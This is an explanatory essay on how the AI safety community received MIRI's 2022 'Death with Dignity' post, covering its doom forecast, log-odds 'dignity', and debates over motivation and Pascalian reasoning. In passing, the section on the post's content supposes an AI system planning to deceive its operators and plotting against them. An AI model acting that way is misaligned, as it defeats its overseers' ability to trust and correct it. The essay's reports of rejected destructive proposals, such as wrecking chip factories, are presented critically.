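# How the AI safety community received MIRI's 2022 "Death with Dignity" announcement

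## What MIRI's leadership announced in April 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked for two decades on the risk from advanced AI. On 1 April 2022 he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the problem MIRI had taken on, and that people working on it should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. The post drew more than 540 comments. It distressed some readers, moved others to take up the work themselves, and started long-running arguments about its forecast and framing.

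Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it becomes more capable than they are. MIRI was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Its leaders expected an AGI with the wrong goals to kill everyone. People in the field call their estimate of the chance of this or a comparable catastrophe their p(doom).

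LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to reason better and who took up AI risk early. Its posters include alignment researchers, programmers, students and people who liked Yudkowsky's essays. Many also belong to effective altruism, the movement that funds and staffs much AI safety work. One newcomer, who clicked on the April 2022 post after recognizing Yudkowsky's name, asked why everyone on the site agreed that AI would destroy the planet. Anna Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board, answered that they didn't, and that an upvote often means "this helps the conversation" rather than "I agree".

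### The message before April

Little in the post was new. On 11 November 2021, MIRI (2021) had published on its blog a transcript of a text chat from early September, in which Yudkowsky took questions from anonymous invited guests. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) begins with a guest asking how he would reassign researchers if he were dictator. He first said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He could only hope for a "miracle", by which he meant that his picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong somewhere in a way that favored humanity. Nobody can name such a surprise in advance, and he thought preparing for it probably looks like trying to die with more dignity on the "mainline", the course of events he considered most likely.

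When another guest asked whether the trouble was mainly technical or social, Yudkowsky said it was technical. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and handle it carefully. Somebody else would get there a year later and, if that was Anthropic, might be careful too. Two years after that, the technology would have spread to Facebook's AI lab, to hobbyists and to intelligence agencies stealing one another's code, and one of them would run it at a lethal level. The careful groups could prevent this only with an AGI powerful enough to stop all the others, and he thought aligning such a system was too hard to do in the three months or two years they would have.

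When a guest asked Yudkowsky what dying with more dignity would consist of, he suggested that more AGI labs might stop publishing their work, and that if several of them had AGI, they might agree not to race. He also suggested that national security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. He wasn't sure anyone could do these things in real life. He thought none of them would save anybody without progress on alignment, and he admitted that he didn't know what to try there.

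Over the following months, in published conversations with other researchers, Yudkowsky used "dignity" to grade disasters. Operators who catch an early AI plotting against them and talk themselves into carrying on die with very little dignity. Those who back off and try to fix the system die with more, but in his telling they still die, because they can't fix it and somebody else presses ahead.

Because of this history, Jeffrey Ladish told readers not to dismiss the post as an April Fools' prank in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply that disputed the post's framing. Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say "basically all those things" at other times of the year. Rob Bensinger, MIRI's communications lead, later guessed that Yudkowsky hadn't expected the post to affect people so strongly, since he had already said much the same in a widely read piece. That's plausible,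 though a headline naming MIRI is harder to miss than an answer partway through a long transcript.

### The post from beginning to end

Yudkowsky wrote in his opening summary that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should put their effort into dying with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky then assessed the field's best hopes. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, but at least knew that it hadn't. He considered the alignment schemes of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, far too complicated to work in practice before DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah studied the internals of neural networks in the hope of reading a system's intentions from them. Yudkowsky wrote that, at the current pace, this work would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a speculative warning that a system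 might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would continue because competitors were close behind.

Yudkowsky had made nearly the same judgments in the November transcript, but there he gave the researchers more credit. He said Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people having any, and that with ten more like him something might go right. He expected Olah to get too little done too late, but said Olah was at least on a path to something important.

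It is hard to stay motivated when the chance of survival is so small that doubling it only moves it "from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky's answer was to have people count dignity instead, which he defined by humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance is worth the same amount however tiny the chance was. By that definition, an action adds dignity only if it makes survival more likely. It also follows, as he noted, that with enough dignity nobody would die at all, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

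Most of the argument depends on this definition, which is easy to miss. "Dying with dignity" usually means giving up the fight and accepting the end, so a reader who assumed that meaning would take away nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice.

The rest of the post is an imagined interview. The questioner begins with this misreading, asking whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky answers, because that would do nothing for the odds. But he adds that he wore himself out somewhat in the years when the odds looked better, and is now trying a little less hard.

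Next the questioner proposes acting as though a clever scheme for saving the world will work, on the grounds that if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky rejects this, arguing that someone who plans around a convenient assumption has stopped working on the real world and will be badly placed to use a real opportunity if one appears. He thinks that in the worlds where humanity survives, people kept facing the facts and so were ready to use a piece of luck when it came.

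Yudkowsky says that running through the streets wailing about doom is undignified because it associates an accurate belief with people who can't control themselves. He says that lying to keep everybody calm is no more dignified. The questioner argues that false hope would at least bring in resources, which could be useful if a chance turned up. Yudkowsky replies that the people who had believed the lie would be no help by then, because they would be out of touch with reality and have no reason to believe anything the liars told them.

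He extended this to breaking moral rules in general. He allowed that there might be something to argue about if a terrible act were really going to save the world, but he thought no such act was available, given how these things go in real life. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He described himself as a relatively safe person to stand next to while the world was ending. When the questioner remarked that some of his fans didn't seem so safe, he answered that he had failed to teach them whatever it is he knows, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try.

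I suspect the announcement spends so long on this because a few people in a large audience may do something desperate if they are told the situation is hopeless. Yudkowsky has the questioner raise this concern.

He replied that he had tried for a while not to panic people, and that this hadn't worked any better than the other things he had tried.

### Whether it was a joke

The sixth and last question is whether all of this is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then qualifies this, calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters ever got that desperate. The questioner is relieved, then confused, and asks which version to believe. Yudkowsky says to figure out what is true. When the questioner presses him to just say, he mentions that many serious people think AGI is thirty years away and that there is plenty of time. He says he expects anyone moved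 by that argument to be happier and more productive believing it.

Many readers didn't know how to interpret this. One said that if Yudkowsky did believe things were this desperate, they would consider his answer a lie of the kind he had argued against two questions earlier. Readers had evidence that he did believe it, including the November transcript and a statement by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, that he knew of no plan with much hope of a good outcome.

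Yudkowsky replied that a lie is something a person says in order to deceive, and that if he says he's a teapot when everyone knows he isn't, that deserves a different word. Someone soon asked what everyone knew in this case. Another objection was that a person who says "April Fools" and then presents a second statement as the real truth is no longer joking, so the second statement has to be honest. Vaniver, another commenter, preferred the word "collusion". In this view, Yudkowsky was offering a way out to people who would rather not believe him. Another commenter felt there was no deception, since Yudkowsky had been open about making his beliefs impossible to read.

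The teapot defense works only if the audience shares the understanding, and the comments are good evidence that it didn't. Whether that makes the answer a lie depends on how much weight one gives to the date and the instruction to find out the truth.

Later that month, Bensinger clarified which parts of the post were jokes, in reply to a reader who had strongly downvoted it. The reader complained that the ambiguity let Yudkowsky make extreme claims while keeping the option of disowning them, and that the post left MIRI's supporters not knowing what the organization would do differently. Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed Bensinger's reply, which said that only the title and the sixth answer were jokes. Bensinger explained that the title was a joke because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of keeping yourself motivated is a strategy. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's sincere view, written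 in his usual colloquial style, and not a preview of something he might say later.

Bensinger also went through what a reader might take the title to mean, and marked each reading true or false:

- Most of the weight in MIRI's research leadership is with people who think humanity's chance of success is very low, and they will make decisions accordingly. True, though he said "a plurality" and added that this wasn't very different from much of MIRI's past.
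- Everyone on the research team puts that chance below about 5 percent. False.
- MIRI requires its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity. False.
- MIRI has given up on reducing the risk. False, "obviously".
- MIRI has made pessimism part of its identity and will refuse to revise it if things improve. False, again "obviously".

Bensinger said that Soares was already pessimistic in 2014, before running MIRI, when he reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 percent. Soares's estimate rose to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, but he later lost that hope. Bensinger could only guess why Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had gone from very gloomy to even gloomier, were less sure which actions would help, and had come to place more hope in the wider community talking candidly.

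### What "0%" meant, and what MIRI's staff believed

Readers disagreed about how literally to take the "0%" Yudkowsky had written for humanity's chances. Bensinger said that it obviously wasn't literal. He read it as a chance too low to estimate precisely, and low enough that a lot of progress would still leave it under 10 percent. Raemon, a LessWrong regular, objected to the word "obviously". Raemon said that Yudkowsky should have written a different number if he meant one, and couldn't tell whether the intended figure was 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Another commenter pointed out that earning dignity by improving the odds makes no sense if the chance is exactly zero. That seems right, but it doesn't show how far above zero Yudkowsky's estimate was.

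When asked about one in a billion, Bensinger said he would be "shocked beyond shocked" if Yudkowsky's estimate were that low. One in 100,000 was well below Bensinger's own figure, but it didn't seem to him to be a misreading of the post. Bensinger, a colleague who had discussed the post with Yudkowsky, could therefore rule out the most extreme readings, but Yudkowsky never gave a number in the comments.

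An earlier survey gives some data on the rest of MIRI's staff. In May 2021, for *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations. Forty-four replied. The five who gave MIRI as their affiliation answered the second question with 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Across all respondents, the median was 30 percent and the mean about 40, so even the least worried of the five gave an answer more than twice the median.

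These figures cover more than the risk of human extinction, though people often treat them as extinction estimates. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do, or did not optimize for, what their deployers wanted or intended. That includes extinction, but it might also include a pleasant enough future that falls far short of what was possible, as one respondent complained. Another, who answered 50 percent, said a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15 percent.

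The sample is also small. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and some of the other 12 may have replied without naming an employer. He warned that the five could be more or less pessimistic than their colleagues. But three of them left at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the bad outcome. That was enough for his purpose, which was to refute the idea that everyone at MIRI thought success all but impossible. He didn't think views had changed much in the year since.

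Yudkowsky no longer expected to win, but he never said that MIRI had given up, and in the same post he told people to keep working on whatever improved the odds. The post contains no research program and no decision about staff or money, so the reader who complained that it announced no change had a point. MIRI did announce a change in a 2024 strategy update, which ranked policy and communications above research. Salamon, who loved the post, thought a satirical newspaper's headline would have been more accurate: Eliezer announces, on MIRI's behalf, that MIRI has adopted a new strategy.

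## The case for speaking plainly and working for "dignity"

In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky objected that people who dismiss a scenario because it seems hopeless do so more than once. Suppose a researcher has a plan that will work only if AGI is thirty years away, and a colleague warns that it may arrive in ten. The researcher answers that everyone is doomed in that case, so one may as well plan for thirty. This sounds reasonable as a single assumption, since there is little point in preparing for a future that nobody can save.

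The researcher next learns that the plan needs rival companies to cooperate, then that it needs a technique nobody has invented, and gives the same answer both times. If the three assumptions are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of being true, all three hold in 0.8 percent of possible futures, and the researcher has nothing to offer in the rest. Yudkowsky wrote that if it were ever rational to stake everything on an unlikely assumption, a person would get to do so exactly once, and that people with this habit usually aren't keeping count.

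He also thought they overrate the schemes they save this way. He compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where things break in ways nobody foresaw, but thought it was worse because nobody could fully test a system before facing the danger. He gave a plan that seemed certain to work on paper perhaps a 50 percent chance in practice, and one that seemed 40 percent likely no chance at all. He offered no data for these very steep discounts. But a reader who rejects them can still accept the point about piling up assumptions, which depends only on multiplying probabilities.

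The commenter Vaniver imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be valuable, and who can't bear to give up as the prospects get worse. Every plan this person makes has to assume that time travel is possible, while someone who settled for flying cars could plan for the world they live in. Paul Christiano, who disliked most of the post, agreed that insisting on one particular way out often dooms people at the start. When a student concluded from the post that the only hope was for alignment to be easy, Christiano called this an extreme case of the behavior Yudkowsky was criticizing.

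Yudkowsky thought only luck could save people, so he can't have meant that they should never count on it. Bensinger's more moderate version of the rule was that the field should put most of its effort into ideas that would work in many different circumstances. An idea that needs a miracle should, in his version, need only one, and an unusually likely one.

### Being ready for good news

Yudkowsky hoped for a mistake in his own picture of the problem, but he expected few mistakes to help. When an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rockets, the rocket usually blows up sooner than expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. Still, if Yudkowsky's picture was right, nobody would survive, so survival required a mistake in it.

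He expected those survivors to be people who had kept facing the facts. Someone who bets on one specific miracle will probably be disappointed, because that miracle is much less likely than a helpful surprise of some kind. By then they will also have spent their time and money on a plan that doesn't fit the world they are in.

Supporters suggested ways to prepare for a surprise, though this is hard when nobody can say what it will be. In the November 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky wanted a way to run large machine learning projects in secret with trustworthy people, because he thought any world that got a lucky break would probably need this to exploit it, but he didn't know how to set it up. Bensinger recommended building teams that are already excellent at running experiments, and working out in advance what evidence would show that a hopeful idea was true. He also wanted people to look for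 AI methods whose results humans can understand, and perhaps to recruit physicists for a fresh perspective. Vaniver's example was electing a president from the rationalist community, which wouldn't solve alignment but would make the government more likely to respond to a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky judged past work in the same way. He wrote that without Chris Olah, it would be much less likely that anyone would even try to read an AI system's intentions from its internals. He thought even a warning that managers ignored was better than none. In his view, nobody could have known beforehand that alignment would be too hard for MIRI, and somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was enough.

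An optimist could endorse nearly everything on these lists, which counts in the advice's favor. One commenter, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about half the time, upvoted the post because the attitude gives the best chance if his assessment is right and doesn't kill anyone if it's wrong. The claim about what survivors would be like is weaker, because it's a guess about futures nobody has seen, and stubborn people who bet everything on one unlikely idea do sometimes succeed. Yudkowsky would answer that they rarely do in a field where so much can go wrong, but that argument depends on alignment being such a field.

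### Lies and last resorts

Yudkowsky opposed hiding the truth, even when it was so discouraging that hiding it might seem kinder and more useful. He thought that good people who lie for their cause make their words worthless as information, and so can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves.

A commenter, Pablo Repetto, found this exaggerated. Repetto argued that somebody who mostly tells the truth still conveys information, that people often don't notice they have been deceived, and that most of us would still do business with a man who lied to his child about the death of the family dog. Alex Vermillion replied that the problem is more like asking prisoners on death row whether they are innocent. If people know you will lie when enough is at stake, they can't trust you in those situations, and someone trying to save the world is always in one. Repetto is right about ordinary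 lies, but Vermillion's answer seems right for people whose whole subject is human extinction.

Vaniver worried that, while telling people alignment is easy might attract researchers, it would also persuade AI developers that their work is safe because somebody else is taking care of the danger.

Yudkowsky argues against unethical acts using the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of the robber getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, the damage to the cause's reputation, and what would happen if everyone did the same. Others think only of the money reaching the poor, and treat the other effects as objections to judging acts by their consequences. Yudkowsky told anyone who doesn't spontaneously think of the side effects to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. Otherwise, he said, they would end up like a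 film villain explaining a grand scheme that the whole audience knows will fail.

In the comments, a user called rank-biserial asked about desperate strategies that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight". The proposals included widespread propaganda and an indefinite halt to the supply of computer chips. Yudkowsky asked whether this would succeed and save the world, and the user said it would buy time. Yudkowsky then asked how likely the world was to survive after three to six more years, and the user admitted that the odds were low. Yudkowsky concluded that the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway. The same user also suggested enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted there was time for it but favored starting, because it seemed "a bit more dignified".

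Rank-biserial also imagined that a third world war might be great, because the two sides would wreck each other's data centers and chip factories. Someone replied that a war would make governments spend trillions racing to build AI first, so everyone would die even sooner. Connor Leahy, who runs the alignment company Conjecture, discussed the similar example of blowing up the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in an interview about the post. He said that anyone who thinks this is a good idea isn't smart enough to be reasoning from consequences, and would do more good by thinking about dying with dignity.

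Yudkowsky made two arguments against unethical plans, and only the first depends on his forecast. He asked why anyone would give up their ethics for a plan that won't even work, which is persuasive only if the plan won't work. Someone who believed a terrible act would raise the chance of survival from 1 percent to 20 percent would have an answer. The bank robbery argument still applies to this person because it is a reason to distrust the 20 percent estimate, and it would be just as good a reason if humanity's prospects were excellent.

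### Counting in log odds

In a sixty-second summary, one LessWrong user described three choices for someone who cares about human survival but sees no decent chance of securing it. They could change their psychology so that bad odds no longer paralyzed them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could persuade themselves that the odds were better, but one false belief leads to others and then to bad decisions. Or they could change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival. Yudkowsky proposed the third option, which the user described as less likely than false hope to lead to bad decisions.

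The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 1 percent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Dignity is the logarithm of the odds. For a chance of survival *p*, its value in bits is:

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Doubling the odds adds one bit, wherever they started.

| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
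| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.0 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 1.2 |

Each bit of dignity doubles the odds of survival, so seven bits would raise a 1 percent chance to about 56 percent. Starting from a chance of one in 100,000, it would take seventeen bits to reach about the same level.

Christiano rejected most of the post's empirical claims, but he liked this measure because it helps people with very different forecasts talk to each other. He gave an example in which Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99 percent and he himself puts it at 20 percent. If researchers then solved a problem both men considered incredibly important, Yudkowsky's estimate might fall to 98 percent and Christiano's to 10. Christiano would seem to value the advance ten times as much as Yudkowsky does, but measured in bits their valuations are close, at 1.2 for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

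Raemon, the LessWrong regular who had objected to the "0%", didn't see what the logarithm added. Another commenter suggested picturing a combination lock in a room too dark to see how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 narrows ten possibilities to one, which provides 3.3 bits of information. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials would then expect to need 6.6 more bits, and someone who thinks it has ten would expect to need about 30, but they can still agree on how much they have just learned.

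Thomas Kwa, another commenter, gave a reason to expect alignment research to behave like this. Suppose success requires research of at least some quality *T*, and the quality humanity achieves follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean *m* and spread *s*. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is then (*m* − *T*)/*s*, so work that raises the mean by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever *T* is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about how hard the problem is will therefore give the work the same score.

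This depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the same piece of work would add more bits the further humanity was from succeeding. People also disagree about which work helps, which is a bigger limitation. Christiano thought the real dispute was usually about how doomed everyone was anyway. But Yudkowsky had just written that Christiano's alignment schemes had no chance of working in real life, and the two of them wouldn't agree on how many bits those schemes were worth.

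### A gamble that the measure gets wrong

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, showed that maximizing the average log odds of survival can lead to bad choices. In her example, one option gives humanity a 0.5 percent chance of survival, and the other is a coin flip between a 0.1 percent chance and a 1 percent chance. The first option has higher average log odds, but the coin flip gives a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55 percent, so anybody who wants humanity to survive should take it.

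In log odds, a chance of 0.5 percent is −7.6 bits. The two results of the coin flip are −10.0 and −6.6 bits, which average to −8.3, the same score as a fixed chance of about 0.32 percent. A person who maximizes average dignity therefore turns down the coin flip, even though this leaves humanity more likely to die.

Taylor added that the measure can make people avoid information. Suppose the coin has already been flipped but nobody has looked. The chance of survival is 0.55 percent as far as anyone knows, or −7.5 bits. Looking will change that to −10.0 or −6.6 bits, an average loss of 0.8 bits, so a dignity maximizer would rather not look, even though the post is about facing reality.

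Yudkowsky replied by comparing dignity to gambling with a limited bankroll. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling your money and a 49 percent chance of losing it all is profitable on average, but someone who accepts it ten times in a row has about a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding bankruptcy. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet does better to risk only a fraction of the bankroll each time and try to grow it by a fraction. He thought working on survival was similar when the odds were low, because people can expect more opportunities to multiply the odds, but not one that adds a large amount of probability at once.

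"Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote. In the short term, he thought people should try to improve the log odds of survival, at least until it is no longer so unlikely. He also thought much of the benefit was emotional, because working on log odds gives people something to feel good about now that points them toward the right long-run policy.

Taylor wasn't fully convinced. She said that if people expect to keep improving the odds, they should raise their estimate of success now instead of waiting for the improvements. But she thought the measure was useful as a heuristic. Some programs solve a puzzle with many constraints by reducing the number they violate, although the aim is to violate none, and programmers train game-playing systems by rewarding them for clearing levels on the way to winning.

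In his reply, Yudkowsky gives up dignity as an ultimate goal. Someone choosing between two big gambles should just compare the probabilities, but dignity is still useful for choosing among many small projects whose benefits multiply. This seems like the right way to think about it. One commenter found the explanation so clarifying that they thought it belonged in the post, and they had a point, since the post only gives the formula.

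### Whether tiny odds justify the effort

Two people can agree that a project is worth one bit and still disagree about whether to do it. A bit adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival if that chance starts at 50 percent, but only a thousandth of a percentage point if it starts at one in 100,000. One commenter thought it more dignified to get something else of value out of the remaining years than to continue work one truly believes is futile. Bensinger called this an arithmetic error, because the long-term future is so much bigger than anyone's next few decades that even a small improvement in its chances outweighs them.

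Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, didn't think people value things that way. She wouldn't accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and said that with Yudkowsky's apparent beliefs she might have given up on alignment. Bensinger said he would accept the year of torture to create ten planets' worth of thriving civilizations, or, if he lacked the resolve, would take a pill to gain it. Kosoy doubted he would take the pill, and thought people often talk about "resolve" to explain away the gap between what they say they value and what they choose. She would also save her own child over a network of distant civilizations she would never hear from.

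Bensinger's example doesn't quite address hers, because it involved ten planets for certain, whereas hers involved a tiny improvement. He acknowledged that the certain version tempted him more, but attributed this to the difficulty of imagining large numbers and an irrational attachment to certainty.

The commenter lexande called his argument a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that handing it over seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. Skeptics have often compared worrying about AI to this, and the usual answer is that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't small. Lexande accepted that answer but argued that the comparison is fair if the chance of *preventing* the catastrophe is tiny.

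Bensinger replied with earlier writing in which Yudkowsky disowned all reasoning that multiplies tiny probabilities of preventing extinction by huge stakes. Yudkowsky distinguished this from making a small contribution to a large effort. He argued that one more dollar will hardly ever decide whether a big project succeeds, but there is nothing wrong with giving it if the project has a serious chance. Giving becomes a Pascalian wager only if the whole route to a good outcome is very unlikely.

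That defends most alignment researchers, but it fits Yudkowsky less well, because his April 2022 post rounded the route's chance of success to zero. Whether his position was Pascalian depends on the odds he had in mind. Bensinger said that one in 100 was obviously far too high for humanity to give up. He agreed that one should give up at some point, but only at odds so low that he didn't think the world could realistically reach them. Lexande drew the line for alignment at about one in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance was above 1 percent. Bensinger also thought that one in 100,000 wasn't a misreading of the post, so he and Lexande could disagree about whether Yudkowsky's own position was Pascalian.

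Other writers have drawn the line elsewhere. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason tolerably well about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at one in a billion. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks without anyone calling it a Pascal's mugging. The same essay gives the example of buildings, which collapse perhaps once in every million years of use because many designers and inspectors work carefully. Each person's work makes very little difference on its own, but we praise them for it.

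This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all small probabilities are suspicious, but it doesn't fully defend the April 2022 post. An inspector slightly improves a system that nearly always works, whereas Yudkowsky was asking people to slightly improve one that he expected to fail. Also, nobody asks the inspector to accept a year of torture.

Lexande also pointed out that the bargain looks worse to someone who cares about people dying but not about future people failing to be born. If 10 billion dollars lowers the chance of 10 billion deaths by one in 10,000, it prevents a million deaths on average, at 10,000 dollars each. Lexande thought the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, could prevent deaths for less money.

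Yudkowsky's post asked people for much less than torture. He was taking time partly off, and Bensinger said that neglecting your happiness and your friends was a terrible strategy for helping the long-term future. If the choice is between alignment research and another interesting job, the odds of success don't have to be very high for the research to be worth doing. Kosoy's objection is a good argument against heroic sacrifice, but she was disputing Bensinger's arithmetic more than Yudkowsky's advice.

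A chance can be too small to feel but still large enough to act on. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the rationalists' winter solstice gathering, borrows the computing term "underflow", which describes a number becoming so small that a machine treats it as zero. The speech presents Yudkowsky's reframing as a remedy for emotional underflow, which fits his own recommendation of it "especially on an emotional level". So feeling hopeless about a 1 percent chance is not evidence that the chance is too small to work for.

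### Readers who welcomed it

Quite a few people found the post a relief. One reader felt calmer and thanked Yudkowsky for being frank. Another doubted that it would demotivate anybody, because it replaced saving the world, which was outside people's control, with a task they could carry out. Somebody replied that they found it severely demotivating. A third reader sent it to his father, an old man with no interest in AI. The father wrote back that no one gets out alive and that his son should pray, which helped the son cope.

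Many of the people who upvoted the post didn't believe its forecast, so its high score is better evidence that LessWrong users valued candor than that they agreed with Yudkowsky. Kosoy was far more hopeful than he was, but she upvoted the post because she thought a community finds the truth faster when people share what they believe. Another upvoter had read a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting doom, and would have given up several months of their life to see it. They considered the post a rant and weren't sure it did more good than harm, but strongly upvoted it as the best available substitute for the list, which Yudkowsky later published as "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

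Anna Salamon, the MIRI board member, said she didn't personally know that humanity wouldn't survive. But she liked having permission to stop forcing oneself to believe that a plan would work, which she compared to falling out of an illusion and noticing one's feet on the ground. She thought people were more creative and had more fun in that state. She also valued the post because it shared many thoughts Yudkowsky had bottled up, so other people could now respond to them. However, she could imagine a bad version of the same attitude, in which people keep living by a story somebody else gave them and only change its ending to "and we die".

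Leahy's reading was the most sympathetic. He thought Yudkowsky was good at noticing "antimemes", ideas that people resist learning because they are boring or hurt their pride, and that a writer has to convey through stories and moods instead of stating outright. That would explain the post's odd form, though it would also excuse almost any confusing writing. Leahy described dignity points as "reward shaping", a machine learning term for giving a system partial credit for progress toward a distant goal. He considered it healthier to give people some credit for coming close than to see no value in a world where humanity loses. He said he expected to die, but was going to give the problem a good shot and have a great time with his friends along the way.

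Leahy's explanation partly changed the mind of Peter McCluskey, whose first reaction to the post had been almost entirely negative. Bensinger defended the post through much of the discussion but didn't recommend its framing to everyone doing this work. He expected different people's minds to work very differently, and told them to try several attitudes and keep whichever helped.

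## The case that the message drains the will to act

A user called AI_WAIFU wrote the most prominent reply to the April 2022 post. The reply begins "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU didn't dispute the forecast, but objected that trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds and whatever people ought to do about them.

AI_WAIFU didn't want to look back, if humanity does survive, and remember having settled for dignity. AI_WAIFU also expected to fight less hard for that goal, because people have to talk themselves into exhausting work, and wrote, "I want a catgirl volcano lair not 'dignity'". The joke makes a serious point, that people work harder for a future they would enjoy than for an honorable defeat. The reply ends with a plan to think carefully, put on some rousing anime music and get to work.

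AI_WAIFU also thought the post went against Yudkowsky's own fiction, a long novel about a rationalist Harry Potter who doesn't talk like this. Said Achmiz objected that Harry has magic and doesn't exist, so his attitude is irrelevant to ours. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had designed Harry to show how a rational hero should behave, so readers can treat the character as an argument. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post. The commenter expected this to do more good without changing the forecast or the arithmetic, though it might convey Yudkowsky's mood less accurately.

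Whether this matters depends on how much people need hope to work. One commenter said that some people can see almost no chance of success and still keep fighting to the end. Another replied that, in their experience, most people can't. Someone else quoted the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who advised fighting as if you are already dead.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought his post deserved more weight than AI_WAIFU's comment because Yudkowsky had spent many years trying to help people become effective at this work. Bensinger replied that AI_WAIFU was making a claim about psychology, not about the odds. That seems right, since someone can know a great deal about AI and still be wrong about what motivates other people.

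Bensinger said he loved both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU was guarding against losing motivation, and that either attitude could go too far.

His advice to keep whichever attitude helps is sensible for individuals, but people can't choose which framings they run into. On the EA Forum, a user named Devin told Bensinger that repeatedly seeing the word "dignity" in MIRI's writing was upsetting. Bensinger apologized. He was confident that many people shouldn't regularly use the framing in their own thinking, but less sure that those who found it valuable should stop mentioning it. If they kept using it, he thought somebody should explain how to make a web browser replace the word with something sillier. Devin suggested that people describe the framing that works for them when explaining how they relate to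 the problem, but use one that works for the audience when doing outreach. The April 2022 post was both a personal explanation and outreach, and its headline named MIRI.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish made a calmer version of the case in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival, but he didn't think "dying with dignity" was the right mindset for doing this.

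His alternative grew out of a conversation in which Eli Rose brought up a strategy for players who are losing at the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An "out" is a card that would let you win if you drew it, or if your opponent failed to draw it. Trying to limit the damage when you are far behind is tempting but nearly always fails. Playing to your outs means working out which draws could still save you and playing so that you win if one of them happens.

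Suppose you will lose in a card game after two more draws. Your deck has 40 cards left, and two of them would win the game, but only if you still have a certain creature on the table. You could sacrifice the creature to block the next attack, which would delay your defeat by a turn but make both cards useless. If you keep the creature and take the damage, you have about a 10 percent chance of winning. You would probably still lose, but you would no longer be using your resources just to delay defeat.

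A player who wanted to maximize the log odds of winning would keep the creature too. Ladish wrote that he thought his strategy and Yudkowsky's were identical, but he cared about the difference in connotations. When he searched for "dying with dignity" on Google, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. The phrase made him imagine somebody peaceful who had stopped fighting, whereas a player looking for outs is alert and keeps trying until the game is over.

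Ladish also disliked being told not to get his hopes up. Thinking about a glorious future helped him get out of bed, and he believed he could do this while being honest with himself about the odds. He had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from hearing Yudkowsky constantly say that every plan would fail. This convinced Ladish that the effect was real, though he didn't know how large it was. He valued Yudkowsky's talent for finding flaws in plans, but thought too few people were trying to come up with good ones.

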